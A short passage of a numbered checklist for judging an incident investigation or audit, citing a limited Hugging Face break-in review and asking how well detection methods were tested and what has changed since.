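2. Who looked, and what were they free to examine? The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in studied only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behavior weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.
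3. What method did they use, and what kinds of fault would it miss? If the next search will use the same method, it will probably miss the same faults.
4. How well did the method work when somebody tested it? A good answer gives the share of planted faults that reviewers found, or the share of audited failures that were already on record. If nobody has measured this, the buyer should allow for the possibility that detection is close to zero.
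5. What has changed since? The system may have had an update, its users may have given it new work, or attackers may have better tools. An operator who relies on bootstrapping has to ask this again before each new period of use.
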